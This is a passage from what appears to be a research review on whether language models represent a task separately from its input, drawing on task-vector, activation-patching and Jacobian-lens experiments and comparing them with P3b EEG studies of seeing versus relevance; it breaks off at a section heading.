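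Is the extra success due to acting at more positions or to the scaling by $w$? Xiong and colleagues tried using only $w$ or only $b$ at the template positions, and accuracy on translation fell from 67% to zero in both cases. They conclude that the two are effective only together. This holds for operators, which act on every layer at once, but an ordinary task vector without any scaling by $w$ reached 44% on the same task. A function vector even reached 57% on removing duplicates in Qwen3-8B, where the operator reached 66%. So the operators work better overall, but they don't prove that a fixed vector can never carry a task of this kind. (The conjecture that a task vector acts like one blended example does imply such limits, for mappings combined with their inverses.)

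#### What changes as examples accumulate

Adding examples changes the operator even if they contain no new information about the task. Let $Z'$ be the total weight a head gives to everything except the examples, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If each of $K$ examples receives weight $c$, then

$$w = \frac{Z'}{Z' + Kc}$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.5 with eight examples, so $8c = Z'$. With 64 examples, $w$ falls to 1/9, or about 0.11, and the head takes far less from the query, although the task is the same.

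This may be why more examples sometimes made the operators worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on reversing sequences and removing duplicates rose and then fell as Xiong and colleagues extracted operators from longer lists of examples. They got better results by splitting the examples into groups of eight and averaging the groups' operators. With this method, increasing the number of examples from eight to 64 raised accuracy from 28% to 46% on removing duplicates and from 52% to 55% on reversing sequences. Correcting $w$ directly for the number of examples gave mixed results, so the falling share of attention may not be the whole explanation.

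Operators from two separate sets of eight examples were very similar. Across models and tasks, their $w$ values correlated above 0.96, and the average cosine similarity between their $b$ vectors was between 0.81 and 0.95. Most of the operator therefore doesn't depend on which examples the model has seen. Whether more examples make the task state more stable seems to depend on the model. Li and colleagues found that as the number of examples grew, task vectors from different prompts generally became more alike in Gemma 3 but less alike in some Qwen3 models.

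### When no task vector turns up

Failure to find a task vector at some position doesn't show that the model doesn't represent the task there. The state at the colon after "Q" seemed useless until Li and colleagues inserted it elsewhere. A method can also fail in a particular model. Some tasks, including English to French, transferred poorly in Qwen3 but not in Gemma 3. Function vectors didn't work at all in Gemma 3, perhaps because its residual stream is too large for the added vector to have much effect.

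Sometimes the later layers could use a task vector at a position where extraction doesn't produce a good one. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors directly to make the correct answers more likely, instead of copying the vectors from a run with examples. In tests on seven tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors reached 83% accuracy at the last token of the prompt, compared with 37–38% for extracted task vectors and function vectors. At the fourth token, the trained vectors still reached 78%, while both kinds of extracted vector fell below 3%.

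The trained vectors show that the rest of the model can use a task signal at the fourth token, but not that the model normally puts one there, since training can find a vector that the model would never produce by itself. Researchers can test whether a state contains usable task information by inserting that state at several positions, including the one just before the answer. They also need to remove the information from a run with the examples in place to test whether the model relies on it, though other tokens may hold a copy.

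## Can the task and the input be changed independently of each other?

Hendel and colleagues' conflicting-task test changed the task but never the input, and independent control requires both.

### The crossed test

Two tasks and two words give four possible answers:

| | "hot" | "tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite | cold | short |
| Translate into French | chaud | grand |

Suppose a model is about to answer "cold" and a researcher patches in an activation from another prompt. If that prompt asked for the French for "hot", the answer "chaud" would be ambiguous, because the patch might have changed the task or might have copied over a finished answer. The other prompt therefore has to differ in both task and word. With an activation from a prompt that translates "tall", each answer has its own explanation:

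- "Chaud" means that the patch changed the task and left the word alone.
- "Short" means that it changed the word and left the task alone.
- "Grand" means that it changed both, or copied the answer.
- "Cold" means that it changed neither.

The model passes if one intervention reliably produces "chaud" and another reliably produces "short"; merely changing the answer isn't enough. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, found directions in activation space along which the activation at an answer was close to a weighted sum of the activations at the query and at the separator before the answer. Such a sum would make separate swaps easy. When they strengthened that separator's component along the best three directions, three of their four models changed their answers in at least 96% of trials. But they counted any changed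 answer, so the intervention may have just damaged the computation.

### A small model that passes

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) ran a crossed test on two-layer transformers in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained the models to predict sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The task is to predict using the right chain's table, and the input is the current state.

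In one training regime, the model memorises the chains and works out which of them produced the sequence. Its first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and a final block combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

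Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector. After 100 states, the latest pair makes up only a hundredth of it, so the vector contains very little information about the current state. Todd and colleagues had to average over prompts to remove the query from their function vectors, but this model does the averaging itself.

To test whether the vector carried only the task, Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector at every position of a sequence from chain B with the corresponding vector from a sequence from chain A. They then compared the model's predictions with those of two predictors. Both used chain A, but one took the current state from the chain A sequence and the other took it from the chain B sequence.

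For example, suppose the vector is patched from sequence A, which is at state 3, into sequence B, which is at state 5. In chain A, state 3 usually leads to 7 and state 5 usually leads to 1. In chain B, state 5 usually leads to 9. The patched model should predict 7 if the vector carries both the chain and the current state, 1 if it carries only the chain, and 9 if the patch does nothing. The results matched the chain-only prediction, and so did the results of patching from B into A.

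This result depends on how the model learned. With fewer than about 94 chains in training, the models memorised them. With more, they first learned a different method that also works on chains they have never seen. In this method, an attention head looks back for earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed. The head's output is then already specific to the current state, so copying it elsewhere should carry the input along with the task. With several hundred chains, a model can use this method for a while, then switch to memorising after longer training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above roughly 5,000 to 7,000 chains, models never switch.

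The separate task vector therefore exists only in models that identify a task they have memorised. Linear decoders also recovered the chain's identity from the vector better than they recovered the transition statistics. Antonyms and capital cities are also familiar tasks for a language model, so results on them may overstate how well a model separates a new task from its input.

### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

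In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small". They had broken the model's activations into features, components that each respond to something recognisable, and they swapped groups of these features separately.

The features for the three parts of the request were in different places. Features for antonyms were active in the middle layers at the final token, those for size in early layers at the word "small", and those for the language in the first few layers at the final token.

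| What they changed | Replacement features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | Heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Another language | The same antonym in the new language |

The first two rows correspond to the two interventions in the crossed test. The replacement features came from English prompts, but the model answered in French or Chinese where appropriate, so the swaps can't have worked by copying an English answer.

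The swap might still have copied an answer, though. The English prompt that supplied the synonym features also asked about "small", so those features might have carried the idea of "little" without its English spelling. A synonym prompt about another word would have ruled this out. The researchers also set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the swap began to work only at about four times. This suggests that the features they replaced were only part of what represents the operation. The result also comes from just one family of short prompts.

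### One input under sixteen functions

Making the same swap under many different tasks is a stronger test of whether the input is represented separately from the task. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens.

The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. If you nudge an activation slightly in the direction for "France", the model becomes more likely to say "France" at some point, either now or later. To find these directions, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same token position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. They averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

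$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Applying the model's usual final step to $J_\ell h_\ell$ then gives a score for every word. The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, which assumes that all layers encode information in the same way. Averaging over many prompts captures what an activation tends to make the model say in general, not just its role in one prompt.

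To replace France with China, the researchers measured how much of each direction an activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions for the old and new words, and $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, then

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the two amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China" ends up with 1 unit of "France" and 5 of "China", and the part of the activation perpendicular to the two directions stays the same.

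The researchers made the swap at every token in a band of middle layers and left "France" in the prompt. They used the same swap whether the prompt asked for the country's capital, language or continent. If the "France" direction represented something like "France, capital wanted", the swap should have worked for only one of these questions. In this example it worked for all three, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

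They then tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions per category and 12 swaps per function. The model's top answer became the correct one for the new input in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials (53%).

Results differed greatly between categories. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the lens direction for the original word was only weakly present in the activation before the swap, as it was for number words. The model may compute with small numbers in another part of its activations, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens directions for number words. In a separate example, the lens did show the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem in the right order, so number words do sometimes appear in its output.

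A swap could also succeed because a word's direction already contains part of the answer. The researchers tested this with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where exchanging the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. If this worked only because the "ant" direction contained some "6", exchanging the animals should take effect at the same depth as exchanging the numbers directly. It took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which is good evidence that later layers worked out the number of legs from the new animal.

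The same method could also change an operation. In one test, the model had chosen A on the previous turn and had to repeat its choice if the outcome made it happy or switch if the outcome made it sad. Exchanging the directions for repeating and switching flipped the answer both ways. This is a much weaker test than the one with 16 functions, because there were only two possible answers. The design of a swap also matters, because a swap can override the result of a task. When the model had to give the Chinese for the opposite of "small", replacing "big" with "long" made it answer with the Chinese for "long". The language stayed the same, but the answer was no longer the opposite of "small".

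### Two parts of a programming task

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested whether models that write code separate what a program computes from the programming language it is written in. Each prompt described a program and then ended with the same fixed text. After the model had read the whole prompt, they blocked attention to the description, so the model had to write the program from what it had stored at the fixed text.

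They expected this stored state $Z$ to be roughly a sum of a part for the function $f$ and a part for the language $\lambda$, plus a constant:

$$Z(f, \lambda) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda)$$

If the model's state is the sum of a task part and a language part, the difference between the states for "multiply the digits" and "add the digits" should be the same in every programming language, because the language part cancels. To test this in Haskell, for example, the researchers averaged the difference over other languages and added it to the state for a Haskell program. The edit therefore contained no information from Haskell prompts, and it counted as a success only if the program ran and passed its tests.

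Edits to the function and edits to the language both worked in two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and the recurrent model RWKV-7, usually almost as well as edits taken from the same language or function. Christensen and colleagues could also start from a prompt that specified neither, add both edits, and get the chosen function in the chosen language. They succeeded much less often when they added a third edit for the strategy (recursion or iteration). Pythia 6.9B, which had little training on code, failed throughout.

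The tests covered four programming tasks that the models could already do from the stored state, and the prompts used the same wording each time, which probably helped. The function and the language are both parts of the task, not inputs like "hot", so the experiment shows that a task can have parts that researchers can change separately. This fits Todd and colleagues' success in adding and subtracting some function vectors.

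Christensen and colleagues also trained two small transformers on artificial data that combined "functions" with "languages". The two predicted the data equally well, but one could attend only to the last eight tokens. In that model, the two edits together worked 99% of the time, compared with 9% in the model that could attend to everything. The unrestricted model could attend to the description directly, so it stored little at the fixed text. Even without any edit, it succeeded only 8% of the time once the researchers blocked the description. The edits therefore failed because they targeted a place where the model hadn't stored the task, and the model might still separate function from language somewhere else.

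### A claimed double dissociation

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, claims to have found separate mechanisms for the kind of task and for the particular pairings in the examples. The *task schema* might be "match a name to a sport", while a *binding* is a pairing such as Tim with basketball. A double dissociation requires one manipulation that affects the schema but not the binding, and another that does the reverse.

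To change the schema, Kim patched the outputs of late MLPs (the blocks that process each position on its own) from a prompt that matched names to foods into one that matched names to sports. The model's predictions shifted towards food words in 100% of trials. To change the binding, Kim copied the whole residual stream from a prompt where Tim was paired with basketball into one where he was paired with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of trials.

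| Patch | Effect on the kind of answer | Effect on the particular pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Late MLP outputs | Shift towards food words in 100% of trials | Not reported |
| Whole residual stream | Not reported | "Basketball" in 62% of trials |

Showing a double dissociation requires results for the two missing cells. The residual-stream patch very probably also affects the schema, because the residual stream includes everything earlier MLPs have written to it. If Kim had copied the residual stream from a food prompt, the model would presumably have named a food. The patch meant to isolate the binding therefore contains most of the patch meant to isolate the schema.

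Kim also made the residual-stream patch after layer 22 of a 24-layer model, when the model had probably almost finished computing its answer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that residual-stream patches this late almost completely determine a model's output. A patch that copies the answer itself would change "tennis" to "basketball" whether or not the model has a separate mechanism for bindings.

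The difference in scope could produce the whole result, especially as Kim also scored the two patches differently. Suppose the model has just one late state, representing the answer "tennis", and the MLP outputs supply part of it. Replacing that part might raise the total probability of food words from 1% to 20% while "tennis" remains the top answer. This would count as a shift towards food, but the test for binding requires the new answer to come first. A model with a single mechanism could therefore score 100% on one measure and less on the other.

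Kim attributes the failures of binding to prior knowledge, but the direction of the effect is unclear. One passage reports 83.3% success where prior knowledge is strong and 41.7% where it is weak, while another reverses the two numbers.

Kim's evidence about the kind of answer is stronger. Across eight models, late MLP outputs from another prompt with the same kind of task preserved an average of 114% of the examples' effect, while those from a prompt with a different kind of task preserved 0.9%. But these layers are 75% to 92% of the way through the model, where Todd and colleagues' function vectors had already lost most of their effect. So the MLP outputs may carry a set of likely answers rather than an operation the model has yet to apply.

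Broad patches are a problem in other experiments too. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) patched activations between prompts with different inputs and different two-step tasks, such as naming the headquarters or the chief executive of the company that makes a product. Some patches made the model more likely to apply the patched prompt's task to the other prompt's company, which shows that they carried the input. But they also raised the probability of the other prompt's complete answer, so the same activation must have carried either that answer or the other task.

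### Where independent control fails

Even a precise swap can fail because a model may hold the same information about its input in several forms. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when they asked for the word for "hello". But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text.

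Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed answers that named the language or required a fact about it, and almost never affected the other two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence didn't show whether a task depended on it. The model could presumably continue the passage using other information about its language, which the swap left in place. So changing the input for one task doesn't necessarily change it for another.

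It is well established that the task and the input can be changed independently in the small models that memorised their tasks. In large models, there is good evidence that researchers can change a country without changing the question about it, and change a program's function without changing its programming language. The evidence for separating an operation such as "give the opposite" from the word it applies to is promising but narrower, because the clearest case involves a few prompts and unusually strong edits. Control is unreliable for number words and for combinations of three edits, and it fails for tasks that don't use the representation that researchers change.

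## Does changing the task change how the same input is encoded?

A model might encode the word "hot" differently when its task changes from "give the opposite" to "translate into French". Stable input encoding, the strictest of the four senses of separation, requires the encoding to stay the same. Most of the swap experiments described so far can't test this, because they measured only the model's answer.

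The order of the prompt matters because an instruction can't affect how the model encodes the tokens before it. Mohapatra and Bassett put the input before the question, which guarantees that the input's encoding stays the same and lets them study what later components do with it. Gurnee and colleagues put the question first, so the encoding can change.

### One set of facts, two questions

Each of Mohapatra and Bassett's prompts describes a small graph with points A, B and C by stating whether there is a connection from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One question is whether a path runs from A through B to C, and another is whether A connects directly to C.

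In one experiment, they edited the model's encoding of a fact. They took the difference between the activations for "A → B: present" and "A → B: absent" and added it to the activations at that statement's tokens before layer 12. The same edit moved the answer much further when the question depended on that fact than when it didn't, so the effect of changing an encoding can depend on the task. Across the three facts, the two effects differed by 13 to 17 logits in Gemma-2-9B and 36 to 52 logits in Qwen3-14B. (A logit is the score a model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities, and a difference of 13 logits multiplies the odds by about 440,000.)

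Much of this difference passes through the tokens after the question. When the researchers left the edited fact in place but restored the later activations at those tokens, the difference shrank by about half in Gemma and by about 97% in Qwen. They restored activations at layer 23 of 42 in Gemma and layer 32 of 40 in Qwen. Gemma therefore had more layers left in which to retrieve the edited fact again, which may explain why the difference shrank less.

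### Switching the question inside the model

For the next experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett numbered the facts and asked "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same about Fact 2. The two prompts differ by one digit, which comes after all the facts. To make the models read the other fact without changing the written question, they built a task vector:

$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = \big\langle H_{\text{read fact 2}} - H_{\text{read fact 1}} \big\rangle$$

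Here $H$ contains the residual stream before layer 12 at every position from the one that specifies which fact to read through the end of the prompt, so $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ has one vector for each of these positions. The angle brackets stand for an average over reference prompts in which Facts 1 and 2 were both present or both absent. Both questions have the same answer in such prompts, so the average difference shouldn't contain an answer.

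The researchers added this vector to new prompts about Fact 1 and subtracted it from prompts about Fact 2. Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers, and neither changed its answer on another 512 where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed no answers. The edit is much broader than Hendel and colleagues' patch at a single position, because it covers every position that the written question could have influenced.

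To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one fact was present, and measured the squared distance between an attention head's two outputs at the final position. A large distance means the head responds strongly to that fact. The table shows results for two heads in each model when the written question was about Fact 1.

| Head | Response to Fact 1, before edit | Response to Fact 1, after edit | Response to Fact 2, before edit | Response to Fact 2, after edit |
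|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 26 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, layer 32 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

The two facts swapped places almost exactly. But the researchers had selected these heads partly because their outputs differed between true and false answers. A head that carries the answer has to respond to whichever fact determines it, so once the edit had switched the answer, these heads were nearly certain to switch too.

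An analysis of every head in both models avoids this selection. If $E$ is a head's response to a fact, its score is

$$Q = \frac{(E_{\text{alt}}^{\text{after}} - E_{\text{orig}}^{\text{after}}) - (E_{\text{alt}}^{\text{before}} - E_{\text{orig}}^{\text{before}})}{\sum_{f=1}^{3} (E_f^{\text{before}} + E_f^{\text{after}})}$$

where "orig" is the fact in the written question and "alt" is the other one. A score of 0 means that the balance between the two facts didn't change, and a score near 1 means that the head switched completely. From the numbers in the table, Gemma's head in layer 32 scores about 0.97. The median score was positive in all three bands of layers after the edit and grew with depth, reaching 0.93 in Gemma's last band and 0.85 in Qwen's.

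This growth fits the idea that successive layers gradually bring the relevant fact to the final position. It would also occur if more heads simply carry the answer in layers closer to the output, so the high scores in the last layers are the weakest evidence that the models read the facts differently. No single head was crucial. When the researchers restored one of the four heads in the table to its output from before the edit, they recovered only 0.6% to 1.6% of the shift in the answer.

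### Does one head's signal always have the same effect on another?

Mohapatra and Bassett found that changing the task changes both which fact an earlier head responds to and how later heads use that head's output. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, for example, nudging one head affected a later head more than twice as much when the question was about the direct connection as when it was about the path.

They examined this more closely in Gemma and Qwen with the two heads from the table. They nudged the earlier head's output in two directions, and recorded the resulting differences $a_k$ in its output and $b_k$ in the later head's output. From these they built a linear map:

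$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{b_k\, a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the map $M$ by a change in the earlier head's output predicts the change in the later head's output. For every prompt, the researchers made one map before the task edit and one after it. They then replaced the earlier head's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact, and predicted how the later head would respond. If the task didn't affect how the later head used the earlier head's output, the two maps would be the same, and their average would predict as well as the map for the current task.

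| Model | Error with the averaged map | Error with the matching map | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 18% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 81% | 5.0% |

The errors are percentages of the error from predicting no response. In Gemma, the matching map predicts well and the task makes a large difference. In Qwen, the gain is statistically reliable but small, and even the matching map captures only about a fifth of the response. The evidence that the task changes how these two heads interact is therefore strong for Gemma but weak for Qwen. The maps were tested on the same prompts used to make them, so it isn't known whether they would work on new ones.

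How one head affects another can change even when the task stays the same. The researchers fine-tuned both models on graph questions and asked, always with the same instruction, whether two connections were both present. The answer depended on one connection only when the other was present. In those cases, an identical change to the earlier head had 1.4 times as much effect on the later head in Gemma, and 1.5 times as much in Qwen, as when the other connection was absent.

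### When the question comes first

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a short passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text that a good prediction depends on.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Asked to predict that word, the model output "unacceptable", so it had used this grammatical property. Asked to name the word's part of speech, it output "adjective". They then applied the Jacobian lens, which scores how strongly an activation disposes the model to output each word, to every token in the passage. "Adjective" was not among the top ten words at any position in the prediction task, but words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the naming task. Similarly, for a passage in the past tense,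 "past" appeared only when the question was about when the events took place.

Four more passages tested British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. The model always predicted words that fit the property, such as "colour" in a British passage. The property's name appeared at several positions when the model had to name the property, but at few or none when it only had to predict a word.

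The experiment covers only six passages, so it shows that the effect occurs but not how common it is. The wording of the questions could also explain part of the effect. "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?" might make a model more disposed to say any grammatical term, including "noun" and "verb". Gurnee and colleagues report only how often the correct label appeared, which doesn't rule this out.

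A related experiment used 11 passages with a fixed line width. To break lines in the right place, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. When the model simply continued the text, numbers almost never appeared in the lens. They appeared when the model had to give the number of characters, and most often when it had to give the first letter of that number, which didn't require it to output a number. In one passage, swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the reported count from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but didn't change where the model broke the line. The researchers counted numbers in the lens across the whole prompt, though, so those counts don't show how much the encoding of the passage itself changed.

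In an invited commentary, two neuroscientists interpret these results as information moving from an automatic to an accessible form when a task requires it (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The information may be copied rather than moved, because the model could still use the property or the character count automatically. The lens alone can't show whether the original encoding stayed the same, because the part of an activation that it can express in words accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

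### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

Gurnee and colleagues measured some of the remaining variance in another experiment. They used 24 stimuli in each of four categories and told the model to imagine that each stimulus had a property it lacked.

| Category | Stimulus | What the model had to imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | JavaScript code | The code is in Python |
| Tense | A sentence in the present tense | The sentence is in the past tense |
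| Part of speech | A noun | The word is a verb |
| Capitalisation | A lower-case word | The word is in capitals |

At the tokens of the stimulus, they recorded how strongly the lens showed the property's name, such as "python". They also built a linear probe for the property itself. For programming languages, this was

$$w = \bar h_{\text{Python}} - \bar h_{\text{JavaScript}}, \qquad w_\perp = w - w_{\text{lens}}$$

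where $\bar h$ is the average activation on real code in each language, and $w_{\text{lens}}$ is the part of $w$ that a combination of 25 lens directions can reproduce. Removing that part means that the probe shouldn't react just because the model has become more disposed to say "python".

The instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations, but the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline in every category. The probe was sensitive enough to detect a change, since real examples of the property, such as actual Python code, moved it by three to six standard deviations.

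The opposite also happened for some categories. A sentence actually in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's ranking. So the lens is probably not just a more sensitive measure of the same thing the probe measures. The researchers took both measurements for both the instruction and the real examples, whereas Kim claimed a double dissociation with only half the necessary comparisons.

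Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, states more generally that Claude has trouble changing patterns the lens doesn't capture. Four probes can't establish this, because each tracks a single direction and the instruction might have changed the encoding in other directions. The probes may also depend heavily on surface features. Python and JavaScript use different keywords, so a probe trained on real code could be detecting "def" and "function", which no instruction can change. A probe trained on the same words with two different meanings would better test whether the model's interpretation had changed.

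The word "Python" in the instruction might also account for part of the lens result. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model copied out a sentence, and just mentioning an unrelated concept made that concept appear in the lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that most of the models tested represented a concept more strongly than usual even when told not to think about it.

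### Is imagining a property the same as needing it?

The instruction to imagine Python asks the model to represent something false, whereas a task that makes a property relevant usually asks it to use something true. For example, one could show the same JavaScript code with the question "What language is this?" or "What does this function return?" and check whether the first question strengthens the model's encoding of JavaScript. It could do so even in a model that doesn't encode JavaScript as Python when told to imagine it. Letting an instruction overwrite what the model had read would often be a mistake.

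The imagination experiment is therefore good evidence that an instruction can add a word to the model's activations without making the model encode the input as something else, but weaker evidence that a task leaves the encoding of a relevant property unchanged. The experiment with paired questions varied relevance more naturally, but it used only the lens. Applying the imagination experiment's probes to those questions would test more directly whether the encoding stays the same.

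### When the task does change the input's tokens

There is evidence that models sometimes store task-specific information with the input. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studied how models find items in a list that meet a condition, such as being a fruit. If the question comes before the list, the model can check each item as it reads and store the result at that item's tokens. The researchers replaced the activations at those tokens with activations for the same items in a neutral prompt. Performance dropped significantly when the question came first, but hardly changed when it came last. So the activations at an item such as "apple" can depend on the task, and the model can rely on the difference. Some tasks seem to need this more than others. Xiong and colleagues' task operators had to act at the input positions to reverse sequences well, but not to translate.

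Storing a match or a position could leave the rest of an item's encoding intact, but a task might remove information. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that examples lead models to remove information the task doesn't need from their hidden states, and that blocking the attention heads responsible significantly lowers accuracy. The input's own tokens could still keep all their information if the removal happens only where the model prepares its answer. If it also happens at those tokens, the encoding isn't stable even in this weaker sense.

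Examples may also change the encoding more than instructions do, as Kirsanov and colleagues found for base models. Mohapatra and Bassett specified tasks with instructions, as did Gurnee and colleagues, so their results may understate how much the input's encoding changes during in-context learning.

### What stays the same, and where

The model may encode the input automatically in its early layers and use this encoding differently for each task in later layers, which would reconcile these results. The experiments support part of this explanation. In Mohapatra and Bassett's prompts, the stable and changing activations are at different positions. Activations at the facts are the same in every layer, and the differences arise at and after the question. The activations at the facts have to be the same because the facts come before the question.

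In the imagination experiment, the stable and changing parts of the activation are at the same tokens and in the same layers, between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. The activation changes along the lens directions for "python" but hardly changes along the probe's direction. Stable encoding is therefore not literally true here, because the activation at a JavaScript token is different after the instruction. The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that the task adds information but leaves the model's original encoding of the property in place. Neither experiment provides direct evidence that the early layers are stable when the task comes first, because the lens is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model and the researchers averaged the probe results over the later layers.

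There is better evidence that a model can use the same content differently for different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction between 38% and 54% of the way through the model barely affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the direction between 75% and 92% made "France" less likely under both instructions. The model therefore needs this representation in the earlier layers to avoid the answer but not to give it, even though both tasks depend on recognising the same country.

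## What do P3b studies separate, and do task vectors separate the same thing?

Studies of the P3b brain wave have separated seeing a stimulus from finding it relevant. Researchers showed people the same picture but changed their task, much as Mohapatra and Bassett kept the facts in a prompt the same but changed the question.

### Why the P3b looked like a signature of seeing

Researchers measure the P3b with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. A single recording is noisy, so they average the response over many presentations of a stimulus and measure the peaks that remain.

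To find brain activity that goes with conscious perception, researchers show people the same stimulus many times at the edge of visibility and compare the trials on which they saw it with the trials on which they missed it. Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014) recount in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness* that the P3b distinguished seen from unseen trials in a wide range of such experiments, and that its size closely followed people's ratings of how visible the stimulus had been. The P3b also fit global neuronal workspace theory, a prominent theory that people become conscious of something when a widespread brain network suddenly "ignites" and makes it available to memory, language and decision-making. A late wave that appeared for seen stimuli looked like a sign of ignition.

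Seeing a stimulus changes what a person does next. In most of these experiments, people had to report on the stimulus. When they saw it, they could hold it in memory, compare it with what they were looking for and decide on an answer. They had nothing to hold or compare when they missed it, even if they still pressed a button. The P3b could reflect any of these later steps. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, compare the problem to finding out whether a refrigerator's light is on while the door is closed. Opening the door turns the light on, and asking for a report may likewise produce the P3b.

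### One display, three tasks

Pitts, Padwal and colleagues showed 32 people a grid of short white lines inside a ring of red disks. The lines kept changing direction, and on 40% of the changes they formed a square for 300 milliseconds. The display was physically the same in all three phases of the experiment:

1. People watched the ring for an occasional dim disk. In a questionnaire afterwards, half of them showed no sign of having noticed the squares, although 240 had appeared in the middle of the screen.
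2. They went on watching for dim disks. The questionnaire had alerted them to the squares, and now everyone saw them, but the squares still had nothing to do with the task.
3. They ignored the ring and looked for a diamond among the lines. The squares now mattered, because people had to tell them apart from diamonds, but they never called for a response.

The table shows the average voltage between 350 and 550 milliseconds after a square, minus the voltage after a random pattern of lines in the same phase.

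| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the squares in phase 1 | 0.04 μV | 0.23 μV | 3.06 μV |
| Noticed them in phase 1 | −0.07 μV | 0.34 μV | 4.10 μV |

Only the values for phase 3 differ reliably from zero, so the P3b appeared in both groups only when the squares became relevant. If the P3b were a signature of seeing, it should have appeared in the first group as soon as they saw the squares in phase 2, and in the second group from the start.

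An earlier wave, called the *visual awareness negativity*, appeared whenever people saw the squares, whether or not the task involved them. Between about 200 and 300 milliseconds, the voltage at the back of the head was more negative after a square than after random lines. People who missed the squares didn't show this wave, but they did show a still earlier negative wave, so their brains had registered the shape without their noticing it.

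In another experiment, Pitts and colleagues used stimuli with different degrees of relevance. People looked for one shape, such as a vertical ellipse, among others that resembled it more or less closely. The P3b averaged 10.5 μV for the target, 4.5 μV for the same shape turned on its side, 3.1 μV for a different shape and 2.0 μV for random lines. So the size of the P3b reflects, at least in part, how well a stimulus matches what the person is looking for.

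### Crossing seeing with relevance

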